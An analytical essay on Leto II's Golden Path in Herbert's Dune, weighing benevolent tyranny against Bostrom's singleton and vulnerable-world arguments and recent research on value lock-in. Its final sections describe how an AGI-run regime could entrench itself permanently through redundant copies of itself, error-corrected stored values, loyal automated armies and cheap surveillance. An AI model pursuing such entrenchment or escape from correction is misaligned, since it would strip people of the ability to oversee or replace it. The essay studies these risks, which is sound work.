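# Leto II's Golden Path in Dune: benevolent tyranny and lock-in

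## What Leto II does in the novels, and why

The Golden Path is the name Leto II Atreides, the emperor in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, gives to his plan for keeping humanity alive and to the future he hopes it will bring about. He carries out the plan as a tyrant, ruling the known universe for some 3,500 years, hoarding the drug that travel between planets depends on, and keeping his subjects peaceful and mostly at home. Then he lets one of them kill him. He intends his rule to leave humanity so spread out and so hard to foresee that nobody can ever rule all of it again. Herbert (1920–1986) tells this story in *Children of Dune* (1976) and *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), the third and fourth of his six *Dune* novels, and shows its results in the last two. Writers on artificial intelligence and the long-term future have since used the story to think about permanent power and what might excuse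 it.

### Paul's trap

The novels take place in a far-future empire of noble houses that has outlawed computers. It relies instead on spice, a drug found only on the desert planet Arrakis. Spice lengthens life and gives some users prescience, the power to see possible futures. The navigators of the Spacing Guild, which controls transport between the stars, use a weak form of prescience to steer their ships. Without spice, according to Touponce's scholarly study of the series, *Frank Herbert* (1988), people cross space "only at a snail's crawl". The Bene Gesserit, a sisterhood that runs its own centuries-long breeding programme, also needs the drug. Spice comes from the life cycle of giant sandworms, whose larvae, the sandtrout, wall off water underground. If Arrakis turns wet, the worms die and spice production ends.

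In *Dune* (1965), Leto's father, Paul Atreides, takes the imperial throne by threatening to end spice production for good. "The power to destroy a thing is the absolute control over it," he says (quoted in LitCharts' *Padishah Emperor Shaddam Corrino IV Quotes in Dune*). His followers, the desert-dwelling Fremen, then fight a holy war in his name. In *Dune Messiah* (1969), Paul estimates that the war has killed sixty-one billion people and sterilized ninety planets.

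Paul foresaw the war but could not avoid it. Herbert explained why in a letter to his editor John Campbell, which O'Reilly (1981) quotes at length in *Frank Herbert*. He compared the prophet to a man in a small boat on a stormy sea, who can see other crests from the top of a wave but not the troughs between them. Seeing the future also changes it, because anyone who acts on what he has seen affects what happens. A prophet who prefers order will keep choosing whatever leads to the future he has already seen, and each choice leaves fewer alternatives open. Near the end, Paul loses his eyes in an attack but still greets his men by name in the street, because everything happens as he remembers it from his vision. He says he meddled in the futures until "they created me". He then walks into the desert, which is the Fremen custom for the blind and the only way he can find to stop being an oracle.

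Prescience is therefore both useful and dangerous in these books. A strong seer locks himself and everyone he rules into one course. The Guild's navigators have a less dramatic version of this problem, because they have always chosen the safe course, which "leads ever downward into stagnation".

### The choice in *Children of Dune*

Leto is about nine years old when he takes up the Golden Path, which his father had given up. He was born with the memories of all his ancestors, so he is a child only in body. A project to turn Arrakis green has run out of control and the worms are dying. In the desert, Leto lets sandtrout crawl over him until they join into a living skin that he cannot take off. The skin gives him enormous strength and a life of several thousand years, during which it will slowly turn him into a sandworm. He spends the following months smashing irrigation canals, which delays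 the greening of the planet by a generation and gives him more time.

He then finds his father, who has survived as a wandering preacher, and the two argue over whose vision should prevail. Touponce writes that Paul had seen this path himself and refused it in horror because he did not want to give up his humanity. *Dune notes*, a web page of quotations and fan argument, calls him a coward who would not make the change "even to save all humanity". But the dialogue quoted on the same page suggests that Paul did not know the path would prevent human extinction. He asks whether the Typhoon Struggle, the upheaval due at the end of Leto's reign, is really necessary. Leto answers, "It's that or humans will be extinguished," and Paul says, "I did not see that among the choices."

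### The plan, step by step

By the time of *God Emperor of Dune*, Leto has a ribbed body seven metres long that weighs five tons, with a human face and arms. All the other sandworms are dead. Arrakis is green apart from one patch of desert that he keeps for himself.

Leto's power rests on the spice. No one produces it any more, and his secret hoard is far larger than the stocks that the Guild, the Bene Gesserit and a few noble houses have left. He rewards people with rations and punishes them by withholding them. The Tleilaxu, a people of genetic engineers, lose ten years' supply after they attack him on the road. The monopoly also guards against rivals, because nobody can move an army between planets or nurture another oracle like Paul without spice.

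With that lever he imposes peace and keeps people where they are. Most of his subjects never travel, and an army of women, the Fish Speakers, enforces the quiet. He means the peace as a lesson, not as a way to stop people from killing one another. In a journal entry that Goodreads' *God Emperor of Dune Quotes* reproduces, he writes that people say they want security but squirm when they get it. He has promised them "a lesson their bones would remember". The danger is people's craving for a protector, which also turned Paul into a god. In an interview that O'Reilly quotes, Herbert said that a world in which war is impossible requires a kind of control that lowers people's consciousness, and that the people around Leto were demanding such a world. Leto gives it to them in full, and for so long that their descendants will never want it again. The confinement also builds up the pressure that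 will later drive them outward.

Leto also runs a breeding programme, which he took over from the Bene Gesserit. The sisterhood wanted to produce someone who could see the future, but Leto wants a person who is invisible to prescience. After thousands of years of crossing his own family's descendants, he gets Siona Atreides, the daughter of his steward Moneo and the leader of a rebellion against him. At times she vanishes from his visions, and her children will inherit the trait. He intends to mate her with Duncan Idaho, a long-dead soldier of his family whom the Tleilaxu keep regrowing from old cells, because Idaho comes from an older human stock. The trait is meant to protect people from any future oracle, human or mechanical, that might track them down or steer them.

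Machines can also hide people from prescience. The engineers of the planet Ix have invented chambers that do this, and by the later novels they have enlarged them into "no-ships". During Leto's reign they are also developing a device to replace the Guild's navigators. People in a hidden ship can escape pursuit, and a ship steered by machine needs neither the Guild nor the spice, so whoever controls the spice can no longer confine humanity. It is hard to say how much of this Leto planned, so "permitted" is probably a safer word than "designed". He relaxes the ancient ban on such machines, stores his journals in a hidden room, and lets the navigation project continue as long as the Ixians send him daily reports. Siona thinks he allows it only because he knows the device is a fraud. The Ixians also use their chambers to hide one of his enemies, Malky, from him.

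The next danger is Leto himself, a ruler whom nobody can remove. He has ordered Nayla, a fanatical Fish Speaker whom he planted among the rebels, to obey Siona in everything, even if Siona tells her to kill him. As his procession crosses a river gorge on the way to his wedding, Nayla cuts the bridge's cables with a laser, expecting her god to perform a miracle. He falls into the water, which is deadly to a sandworm, and dies on the bank after telling Siona and Duncan where to find his hoard. The sandtrout that leave his body will in time turn Arrakis back into desert and produce new worms, each carrying what he calls "a little pearl of awareness", a mute fragment of himself.

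Leto's death ends the order that fed and restrained everyone. The novels give few details about the Famine Times that follow, but these lead to the Scattering, a mass migration beyond the known universe. The Scattering addresses the danger of having all of humanity in one place. *God Emperor of Dune* closes with a document set nearly two thousand years later, which reports, in Touponce's summary, that "no death can find all of humankind".

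### What was going to kill everyone

Herbert gives his fullest picture of the threatened extinction in the scene where Leto tests Siona. Leto walks her into his private desert. She wears a stillsuit, which recycles the body's moisture, but leaves the mouth flap open to talk. He says nothing about it for two days, and by then she must either die of thirst or drink the spice-laden fluid his body produces. She drinks, and the spice gives her a vision of machines hunting down the last people alive. Herbert describes "cowering humans in their burrows aware only that they could not escape", and a mechanical noise getting nearer. Siona despises Leto as much as before, but she now knows what he fears.

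*Dune notes* sensibly explains why Siona can see these people even though most of humanity will one day descend from her and share her invisibility. Her vision shows the future that would have come without the Golden Path, in which she has no such descendants.

The origin of the machines is less clear. Earlier in the novel, Leto tells Hwi Noree, the Ixian ambassador he plans to marry, that Ix once considered building a self-propelled weapon with a machine mind. It would have improved itself, sought out life and reduced it to inorganic matter. Touponce identifies this weapon as the source of the extinction, but only as an inference. Leto's dying words lend it some support. He tells Siona and Duncan not to fear the Ixians, who can still make machines but can no longer make *arafel*, which Siona explains as the cloud darkness of holy judgment.

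Other passages hardly mention machines. When Duncan asks for a frontier he could escape to, Leto replies that there is none, because humankind is "like a single-celled creature, bound together by a dangerous glue", which grows but does not separate. In *Children of Dune*, published five years earlier, Leto and Paul discuss the extinction without saying what would cause it. O'Reilly, who wrote about only the first three novels, took the threat to be stagnation "and eventual death". He could draw on an interview in which Herbert said that "human beings are not through evolving" and that to survive they would have to do things that let them keep evolving.

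The two accounts are largely compatible. The machines are one way for everyone to die, and a single empire in which anyone can find anyone else would allow one such cause to reach everybody. Herbert could have replaced the machines with a conqueror or a hostile oracle and left most of Leto's plan unchanged.

The sequels that Brian Herbert, the author's son, wrote with Kevin J. Anderson, *Hunters of Dune* (2006) and *Sandworms of Dune* (2007), give humanity a named machine enemy, Omnius. Hachette UK's *The Butlerian Jihad* (2012) describes the same writers' prequel, in which computers of that name have already ruled humans brutally for a thousand years. None of Frank Herbert's six novels contains Omnius. Brian Herbert has said that his father's notes for a seventh book turned up in a safe-deposit box, but *Dune notes* points out that the sequels turn an elderly couple, whom *Chapterhouse: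 Dune* presents as highly evolved shape-changers, into Omnius and a robot companion. Anyone who cites the Golden Path as a plan against a known AI adversary is relying on Brian Herbert and Anderson's books.

### The Butlerian Jihad

Computers have been outlawed since the Butlerian Jihad, a revolt some ten thousand years before *Dune* opens. As Sci Phi Journal notes, its name alludes to Samuel Butler, who published the satirical novel *Erewhon* in 1872. The glossary to *Dune* defines the jihad as a crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots" that lasted 93 years and left behind the commandment "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

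The characters who talk about the Jihad describe a revolt against people's dependence on machines, not a robot uprising. In *Dune* a Bene Gesserit elder tells Paul that men once turned their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them". Leto, who has ancestral memories of the period, says that the target was "a machine-attitude as much as the machines", which people had allowed to usurp their capacity for "living judgments". In one of those memories a preacher tells his congregation, "Humans must set their own guidelines." Leto's aunt Alia, who also has ancestral memories, wishes for a compliant machine to advise her because "You could never distrust a machine", which would be strange if she remembered machines trying to wipe out humanity.

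These passages, most of which *Dune notes* collects, make a good case, though not a conclusive one, that the revolt was against handing human judgment to machines and to the people who owned them. Leto's phrase "as much as" leaves the machines among the targets. The glossary lists conscious robots, and another passage describes an age when an artificial intelligence "guided" humanity, which could mean many things. Part of the argument also rests on the absence of any mention of a massacre by machines, but the quoted lines are few and short. Herbert never wrote the full history, though Willis McNelly, who compiled *The Dune Encyclopedia*, recalled that the two had discussed a prequel about the Jihad before Herbert died.

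Herbert did not believe that computers would overthrow humans, at least not the computers of his day. In *Without Me You're Nothing*, the guide to home computers that he published with Max Barnard a year before *God Emperor of Dune*, he wrote that a victory of computer intelligence over human intelligence "makes good science fiction drama, but it ain't gonna happen".

### After the Scattering

*Heretics of Dune* (1984) opens fifteen hundred years after Leto's death, and in several respects he has got what he wanted. One line reads, "No single force will rule all of our futures completely, never again." Humans live in more places than anyone can count, some of them in other universes. The Tleilaxu now grow spice in tanks and Ixian machines steer ships, so space travel no longer depends on Arrakis or the Guild. Siona's descendants carry her invisibility to prescience.

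Fragments of Leto's mind survive in the new sandworms, and a church worships him as the Divided God. Touponce reads the fragments as "an oracular force" that still holds the Bene Gesserit in bondage. Taraza, the head of the sisterhood, considers this hold so dangerous that she plots to have Arrakis destroyed, keeping a single worm to start again elsewhere.

The destroyers are the Honored Matres, women who have come back from the Scattering and are descended from Leto's Fish Speakers and from Bene Gesserit who fled at the same time. They rule by fear and by a technique of sexual addiction, and they will burn most of a planet to kill one man. In *Chapterhouse: Dune* (1985) they have wiped out the Tleilaxu worlds and are destroying the Bene Gesserit strongholds one by one. They are also fleeing a stronger power somewhere in the regions that Leto's people settled. Its members are descended from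 Tleilaxu shape-changers, absorb the minds of those they kill, and "play with whole planets and civilizations", as Touponce puts it. The Scattering has produced new tyrants, but so far none of them can reach everyone.

The Bene Gesserit respond with a second Scattering, sending ships to places nobody at home knows. Duncan Idaho also leaves, in a stolen no-ship, and arrives among stars he does not recognize. "We're an unidentifiable ship in an unidentifiable universe," he says. Herbert died the year after the novel was published, leaving the ship's fate unresolved.

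## The argument for a tyranny that saves humanity

Leto never lays out his case in one place, but his conversations in *Children of Dune* and *God Emperor of Dune* supply the pieces. Put together, they make an argument with five premises:

1. Humanity will die out unless someone intervenes.
2. Only the Golden Path prevents this.
3. The survival of humanity outweighs thousands of years of oppression.
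4. The ruler will carry the plan through and then let go of power.
5. The ruler does not need the consent of the people he rules.

Anyone who accepts all five premises will find it hard to condemn him, but his defense depends on every one of them. If no extinction was coming, or if a milder plan would have stopped it, he oppressed people needlessly for 3,500 years.

### Does Leto know that extinction is coming?

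Leto's evidence is his prescience. William Peden, in *Prisoners of Prophecy*, an essay on decision theory in the *Dune* novels, describes this power as a vastly enlarged version of what people do when they model the climate under different policies and then pick one. Leto sees the probable results of each choice open to him, rather than a single fixed future. Peden then applies the rule that if you prefer every possible result of one action to every possible result of another, you should take the first. So if Leto believes that the Golden Path will inevitably turn out better than any alternative, it is rational for him to follow it.

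This endorsement is weaker than it sounds, because Peden uses "rational" in the decision theorist's formal sense, which requires only that a person's beliefs and desires fit together. A man who is convinced that his neighbours are poisoning him is rational in this sense when he moves house. Leto could meet this standard even if his belief were false, or if no good person could want what he wants. Peden notes that Aristotle would have asked whether a good person could want such a thing before calling anyone rational.

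One reason to doubt Leto's belief is that prescience in these books partly makes the future it sees. In a *Dune Messiah* passage quoted by O'Reilly, Paul wonders whether "the oracle made the future" instead of telling it. If so, Leto created some of his own evidence. By the time of *God Emperor of Dune* he has cornered the spice, grounded most of humanity and kept rival seers from emerging, so it is not surprising that he sees no other way forward. His best reply is that he compared the alternatives as a child, before he had closed any of them off. But even then he does not sound certain. He tells his father that he has "no faith other than what I create", and he reflects that gamblers always set the markers of such a path. Peden's rule requires more than a gamble, even one with excellent odds.

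Leto's subjects have much less evidence. Siona's only evidence is her vision in the desert, which comes from Leto's own body during a test he runs. A ruler who wanted to deceive her could have arranged the same test. Readers have more reason to trust the vision, because Herbert can decide that it is true. But humanity's survival in the later novels does not prove the vision true, since people would also have survived if no machines had been coming.

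### Is there really only one way?

Herbert disliked this kind of claim. In 1981, the year *God Emperor of Dune* came out, he told Mother Earth News that he was most suspicious of would-be reformers with "only one course of action in mind".

The novelist Kate Heartfield (2018), in *The One Book That Made Me Take the Long View*, turns this suspicion into an argument. She compares Leto's situation to Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a prisoner must choose between two doors, one hiding a lady and the other a tiger, except that Leto faces endless tigers and only one lady. Storytellers like this set-up because it justifies any sacrifice. She thinks the real future is a "wicked problem", a term Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber defined in a 1973 paper on planning. You cannot define such a problem first and solve it afterwards, because how you define it shapes the response.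 Answers to it are better or worse, never simply correct, and each has consequences that you could not foresee with any amount of data. She argues that humanity's survival is a problem of this kind, so nobody can solve it once and for all.

Heartfield makes a large concession when she admits that she has no answer to an imaginary emperor who really does foresee how everything will turn out. Her objection applies only to people in the real world who borrow Leto's reasoning, and even against them it proves a little less than she wants.

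Some dangers do have a single remedy. Heartfield's own example is an asteroid. She is right that deflecting one depends on many earlier decisions and has effects nobody can foresee, but if it is going to hit, someone has to deflect it.

Another part of Peden's essay gives Leto's case some support, though Peden does not use it this way. He imagines Paul facing a rival seer with equal powers. Each would most like to rule alone, would settle for ruling jointly, and would rather fight than be ruled by the other. Fighting is therefore the better choice for each seer whatever the other does, and they end up in a war that neither wanted. Ordinary people can often avoid this outcome if they expect to meet again, because each can punish a betrayal next time. Seers who can foresee their last meeting cannot avoid it, because both will fight at that meeting. Neither then gains by cooperating at the one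 before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting.

Whether this is a reason to allow only one oracle at a time depends on what the seers want. Two who preferred joint rule would have no trouble, and Leto worked with his twin sister Ghanima, who was also prescient. The example gives him no reason to keep ordinary people at home.

### Survival against oppression

In a 1980 interview, which the fan site The Augustry transcribed as *Frank Herbert Fullerton Archival Audio*, Herbert called it a marvellous idea that people might be alive and enjoying their lives 100,000 years from now. If humanity lasts only that long, Leto's reign takes up 3.5% of the time. Anyone who adds up good and bad lives across the whole future will probably accept his tyranny in exchange for humanity's survival.

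If we add up lives this way, a long enough future will excuse almost anything, including Paul's sixty-one billion dead. O'Reilly calls the plan "so monstrous that no amount of good intentions will justify it". Leto does not really disagree. When his father asks whether his path is any better than Paul's own, he answers, "Not one whit better. Worse perhaps." He says only that the Fremen know how to choose between evils. This is a stronger position than claiming to be innocent, because his path could be evil and still be better than the alternative. But it depends on whether he is right about the options.

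Heartfield adds that the only difference between what Leto does to people and what he wants to spare them is that he means his version to be temporary. The case for his tyranny therefore depends heavily on his leaving.

### Will he let go?

Leto does leave, but his subjects can't know that he will. In the thousandth year of his reign, nothing they can observe distinguishes him from a tyrant who plans to stay. As Heartfield points out, many strongmen have come to power by presenting themselves as the alternative to something worse. His subjects can't test his intentions by rebelling either, because he manages the rebels. At the end of *Children of Dune*, he gives the heir of the deposed imperial family the job of resisting him and promises to "make it official".

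Leto might reply that a seer can foresee his own behaviour. Peden discusses this using the work of the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, who argued that self-knowledge makes people freer. Leto can see that some plans are too ruthless or painful for him to complete, so he can avoid committing to them. Presumably he would also notice if he were the kind of ruler who clings to power. But Hampshire thought that people cannot predict their own decisions the way they predict other events. Until you decide, you can learn only the limits of your choice, and knowing what you will do amounts to having decided it. On this view, Leto cannot check in advance that he will step down. He has to decide to step down and then keep to that decision for 3,500 years while he turns into another kind of animal.

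One of Leto's motives, which most tyrants lack, is a wish to die. Ghanima says he comes back exhausted from running in the desert and begs for a way to end his life.

### Consent

Leto's subjects suffer mainly for the good of their descendants. People often call his rule paternalistic, but paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. Leto is more like a general conscripting soldiers than a strict parent, which makes his position harder to defend. A parent can hope that the child will be better off and one day grateful, but most of Leto's subjects live and die under the peace without gaining anything from its lesson.

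The plan looks paternalistic only if we treat humanity as a single student living through the whole reign. Herbert's remark that people were demanding such a world suggests this view. But people can want security without agreeing to millennia of confinement, and those born in the middle of the reign had made no such demand.

A defender could point out that governments regularly coerce some people for the sake of others, as with quarantines and conscription. People who do not exist yet cannot vote, so someone has to speak for them. Herbert saw himself in that role, though it does not entitle anyone to rule people who are alive now. In the Augustry transcript he describes himself as "one of the few champions of our descendants", but he also says that no individual has a perfect view of what survival requires, and that he certainly does not claim one.

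Quarantines also differ from the Golden Path in that officials have to explain them and courts can end them. Leto explains himself to very few people. Perhaps a full explanation would have spoiled the lesson, but a mistaken ruler could offer the same excuse.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The closest argument in philosophy is in Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn mostly beneficial white balls and some grey ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves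 the "semi-anarchic default condition".

That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing even the most widely condemned crimes. The world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

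He argues that changing people's motives will not help much if one person whose motives haven't changed is enough to cause the disaster. A general defence would need extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones that computers monitor in real time. At about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. The system might have to exist before the danger appears, because there may be no time to build it afterwards.

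Bostrom qualifies his argument in ways that Leto does not. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His argument supports only the power to prevent catastrophes, not a breeding programme or a general ban on travel. He also admits that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", and he does not say whether the benefits outweigh such risks.

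Herbert worried about the same danger and drew the opposite conclusion. He told Mother Earth News that small groups might soon be able to threaten governments with incurable diseases. He said world government could not cope because every attempt at control creates further things to control. He hoped instead that families and communities would raise children to be moral, the kind of remedy Bostrom thinks is too weak against a lone destroyer.

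In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a published reply to Bostrom, Milan Ćirković argues that control can increase the number of destroyers. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If totalitarian rule radicalizes people like this, more surveillance could produce more would-be destroyers, who would then seem to justify still more surveillance. His main illustration is a fictional character, and he does not estimate the size of the effect. He offers the point as an addition to Bostrom's proposals and grants that in an unlucky world something like the tags might be necessary.

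Leto's plan relies on this effect, since he needs his subjects to hate being ruled. The plan works because his enemies want to kill only him. If they had had a black ball, acting on the same hatred could have killed everyone.

Ćirković also writes that settling space, a remedy much closer to Leto's own, would protect people against almost any catastrophe, though it is not a near-term prospect. A scattered humanity would be very hard to police, but no single disaster could reach all of it.

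### A worked example

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much Leto's certainty matters. Suppose that survival in freedom is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and survival under a permanent tyranny is worth *v*. If the risk of extinction without a tyrant is 10%, the expected value without one is 0.9.

Now suppose that a tyrant would halve the risk to 5%, but has a 50% chance of never letting go. The expected value is

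0.95 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × *v*) = 0.475 + 0.475*v*.

This beats 0.9 only if *v* is greater than about 0.89, so the tyrant is worth having only if permanent tyranny is nearly as good as freedom. Even this calculation favors the tyrant, because it treats the oppression before he gives up power as harmless.

If permanent tyranny is instead as bad as extinction (*v* = 0), people would have to be about 95% sure that he will leave. Alternatively, if the chance of his leaving stays at 50%, the risk without him would have to be above two-thirds.

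Leto puts very different numbers into the same sum because he is certain that humanity will die out without him, that it will survive with him, and that he will give up power. That gives 1 against 0, so the value of *v* no longer matters.

### What Herbert intended

Herbert said many times that he meant the books as a warning. Heartfield quotes a 1982 television interview in which he gave his message as "Don't trust leaders to always be right." He also said, half-jokingly, that Richard Nixon was his favourite president because he had taught Americans to distrust government. Many people read the Golden Path as a similar lesson against autocracy. Leto deliberately teaches all of humanity the distrust that Herbert thought Nixon had taught Americans unintentionally.

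O'Reilly, writing about the first three novels, guessed that the plan would not turn out as Leto expected and called it as much a sham as Paul's. The later books mostly show that Leto was right, which is odd for a series that warns against trusting leaders.

Heartfield has another reason to doubt that the warning works. Leto is a sympathetic protagonist, and *God Emperor of Dune* is told mostly from his point of view. She thinks the first four novels are less about how people respond to tyrants than about "why tyrants believe it is necessary to become tyrants".

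Herbert wanted to draw readers in. In the 1980 interview he says he made Paul a leader people could admire for good reasons, and he laughs about readers finding they have been rooting for the wrong side. This works with Paul because *Dune Messiah* shows the harm his victory caused. Readers of Leto's story never get such a clear reversal. Leto tells a rebel that she hates "the predator's necessary cruelty". Heartfield objects to the word "necessary", and says she does not know whether Herbert also thought it was wrong.

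## Is Leto's empire a case of lock-in?

Leto's empire looks permanent while it lasts, because one ruler controls all travel between planets, has no foreign enemies and lives for thousands of years. Then he arranges his own death, and the worlds he held together drift apart permanently. Whether this counts depends on the definition of lock-in, which is easy to confuse with rule by a single power or with stagnation.

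### One power at the top

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a dictator, but it could also be a democratic world republic, a powerful enough machine, or a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else.

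For most of his reign, Leto fits Bostrom's description of a singleton. The Guild, the Bene Gesserit and the Ixians keep their own aims, but a singleton can contain many independent agents, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom's main worry about singletons also applies to the empire. A badly run country may lose people to emigration, pick up ideas from better-run neighbours or fall to invaders, but a bad singleton has no neighbours to change or replace it in these ways. Duncan is asking for such a neighbour when he asks Leto for a frontier to escape to.

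Leto's empire looks less like a case of lock-in towards the end. Leto could presumably have had Siona killed, so her rebellion alone does not show that he had lost control. But she vanishes from his visions, and Ixian chambers hide Malky from him, so he is becoming less able to stop threats as well as choosing not to. After the Scattering, nobody holds his position. Bostrom writes that a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent colonies lay within reach, and the Honored Matres show that such colonies do lie within reach.

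### Values that stop changing

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the long-term future as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards. In global value lock-in, the feature is what powerful people or machines value. They might have ended up with many different values before lock-in, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt one from outside it. The paper also applies the term to periods that end, provided they last at least millions of years and make a large difference to how well the future goes.

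Leto's reign lasts about 3,500 years, far too short to meet a million-year standard for lock-in. It also changes values less than its length suggests. He restricts what the Bene Gesserit, the Ixians and the Tleilaxu can do, but there is little sign that he changes what they want.

The philosopher William MacAskill made value lock-in a main theme of his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), describes it as the time when "the values that control actions stop changing". The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilization's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because it depends on whose options you count. In Leto's empire, for example, his subjects can hardly change anything, but he can end the whole arrangement whenever he likes.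 Finnveden and colleagues ask instead what an extremely well-informed observer would predict. An observer who knew Leto's plans would have predicted from the empire's first year that it would end.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates why the difference between long and permanent matters so much. In its example, terrorists have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A world government would remove the risk but make civilization 5% less valuable at all future times. Creating it would be a mistake, because a guaranteed 95% of the future's value is worth less than a 99% chance of all of it. But if the same 5% loss lasted for only 3,500 years out of a million, it would reduce the total value by less than 0.02%, and the government would be well worth having.

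### Stagnation

A stagnant society changes very little, but it may still be able to start changing again. Japan almost completely suppressed guns during its isolation, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Stagnation can also be a tool of lock-in. A regime that feared any shift in its values could halt science and philosophy so that it never had to apply those values to anything new. A locked-in world could also keep changing. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) gives the example of a society stuck in endless cycles of boom and bust.

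Stagnation best describes ordinary life under Leto, though the description is incomplete because the Ixians keep inventing things. Japan ended its isolation under pressure from outsiders, but Leto's empire has no outsiders, so he has to create the disruption that will end its stagnation himself.

### What Leto does make permanent

Leto takes supreme power so that nobody can hold it again. His office ends with his death and later generations can ignore his creed, but he leaves two conditions they cannot easily undo. Siona's descendants are invisible to any oracle, and humanity has spread too far for anyone to bring it back together.

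Finnveden and colleagues give an example of lock-in that is almost exactly what happened when Leto's empire broke up. They write that if many independent groups sent out colonists in different directions, global coordination could become "permanently infeasible". So by their definition the break-up was a lock-in event, although the empire itself was never locked in.

Leto's Golden Path permanently takes away the option of a single government for all of humanity, but it doesn't lock in values, because the people who hold power after the Scattering are free to want different things. Bostrom thinks that some problems, such as arms races or a ruinous scramble for resources in space, may need a singleton to solve them. If people a million years after Leto wanted a fair and democratic government for all of humanity, they could not have it, however good their reasons. A constitution can include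 a procedure for amending it, but there is no such procedure for a gene spread through the population or the distance between galaxies.

In what MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox, people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. But institutions need guardians, who can become a threat themselves. Leto's two conditions need nobody to uphold them, which makes them safer from abuse but much harder to correct. MacAskill also writes, in a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), that "transparently removing the risk" of value lock-in would be better than locking in even open-minded values. Leto removes much of that risk, but he does not do it transparently.

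Permanent openness is therefore a loose kind of lock-in, since it rules out only one political arrangement and leaves people free to try the rest. Leto's lesson about rulers is more intrusive, because if it worked perfectly, everyone would inherit one man's conclusion about politics. It doesn't seem to have done so, since the Honored Matres rule by fear and people obey them.

### Why his rule could end

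Leto's empire depends on his own survival, a shrinking stockpile of spice and guards who obey him, and he has no successor. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove nearly all such weaknesses. They claim only that a lasting order would be feasible, and they assume that people will have learned to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

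Leto avoids dying of old age for 3,500 years, but he eventually dies after falling into a river. He leaves a piece of himself in each new sandworm, but these pieces cannot speak. An AI ruler could keep copies of itself all over the world, so that only a global disaster or deliberate action could destroy them all. Its stored values need not decay either. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of corruption, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a vote among five is wrong about 0.001% of the time.

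Even a perfectly stored mind can change as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could restart an untouched copy of its original AI and ask it to judge any important decision. It could also give several copies the evidence in different orders and compare their answers. Leto has no such copy, so nobody can ask the nine-year-old who chose the plan whether the worm he became is still following it.

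The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Immortality might remove that source, but it would not be enough to keep a ruler in power. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and his co-authors cite, found that dictators would last only four years longer on average if they did not age. Immortality would not stop a ruler's values from changing either. Hanson points out that cities and nations can go on indefinitely while their values change a great deal. Forethought suggests that a digital Stalin could solve the succession problem by filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

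Human rulers depend on supporters who might desert them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn that a dictator with a loyal automated army would not need such supporters. Nayla was following Leto's orders when she cut the cables, and a robot with the same orders would have done the same. Automated enforcement could carry out a ruler's plan to step down as faithfully as a plan to stay. If other people could inspect the machine, they would have an assurance that Leto's subjects lack that the ruler would step down as planned. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such tools "commitment technology" and warn that they could also bind people to agreements they come to regret.

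**Resources.** Leto's spice hoard shrinks with every ration he hands out, whereas an AI-run state could produce its own energy, equipment and workers. Watching everyone would be expensive at first. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour in 2022, or nearly $90,000 a year to watch one person around the clock. They expect computing to get much cheaper and the economy much richer.

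They also list what a dominant institution would have to prevent: weapons of mass destruction, rival powers of similar strength and unauthorised space travel. Leto prevents much the same things for 3,500 years and then lets everyone leave.

A regime would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that secures itself for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods kept doubling, nine of them would outlast Leto's reign. Leto instead uses his reign to breed someone he can't see with his prescience. MacAskill grants that a dictator might choose to give up power, but he thinks the people most likely to become global dictators are also unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic.

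### Could any order last?

Evolution is one reason to doubt that a tyranny like Leto's could be locked in. As long as a species reproduces with mutation and selection, any heritable trait that helps people have children under the tyranny will spread. After tens of thousands of generations, the regime will be ruling a population very different from the one it learned to control, and the rulers' own descendants will have changed too. Leto's breeding programme is a faster and more deliberate version of this process. At 25 years to a generation, it takes him about 140 generations to produce Siona, who is invisible to the prescience he rules by.

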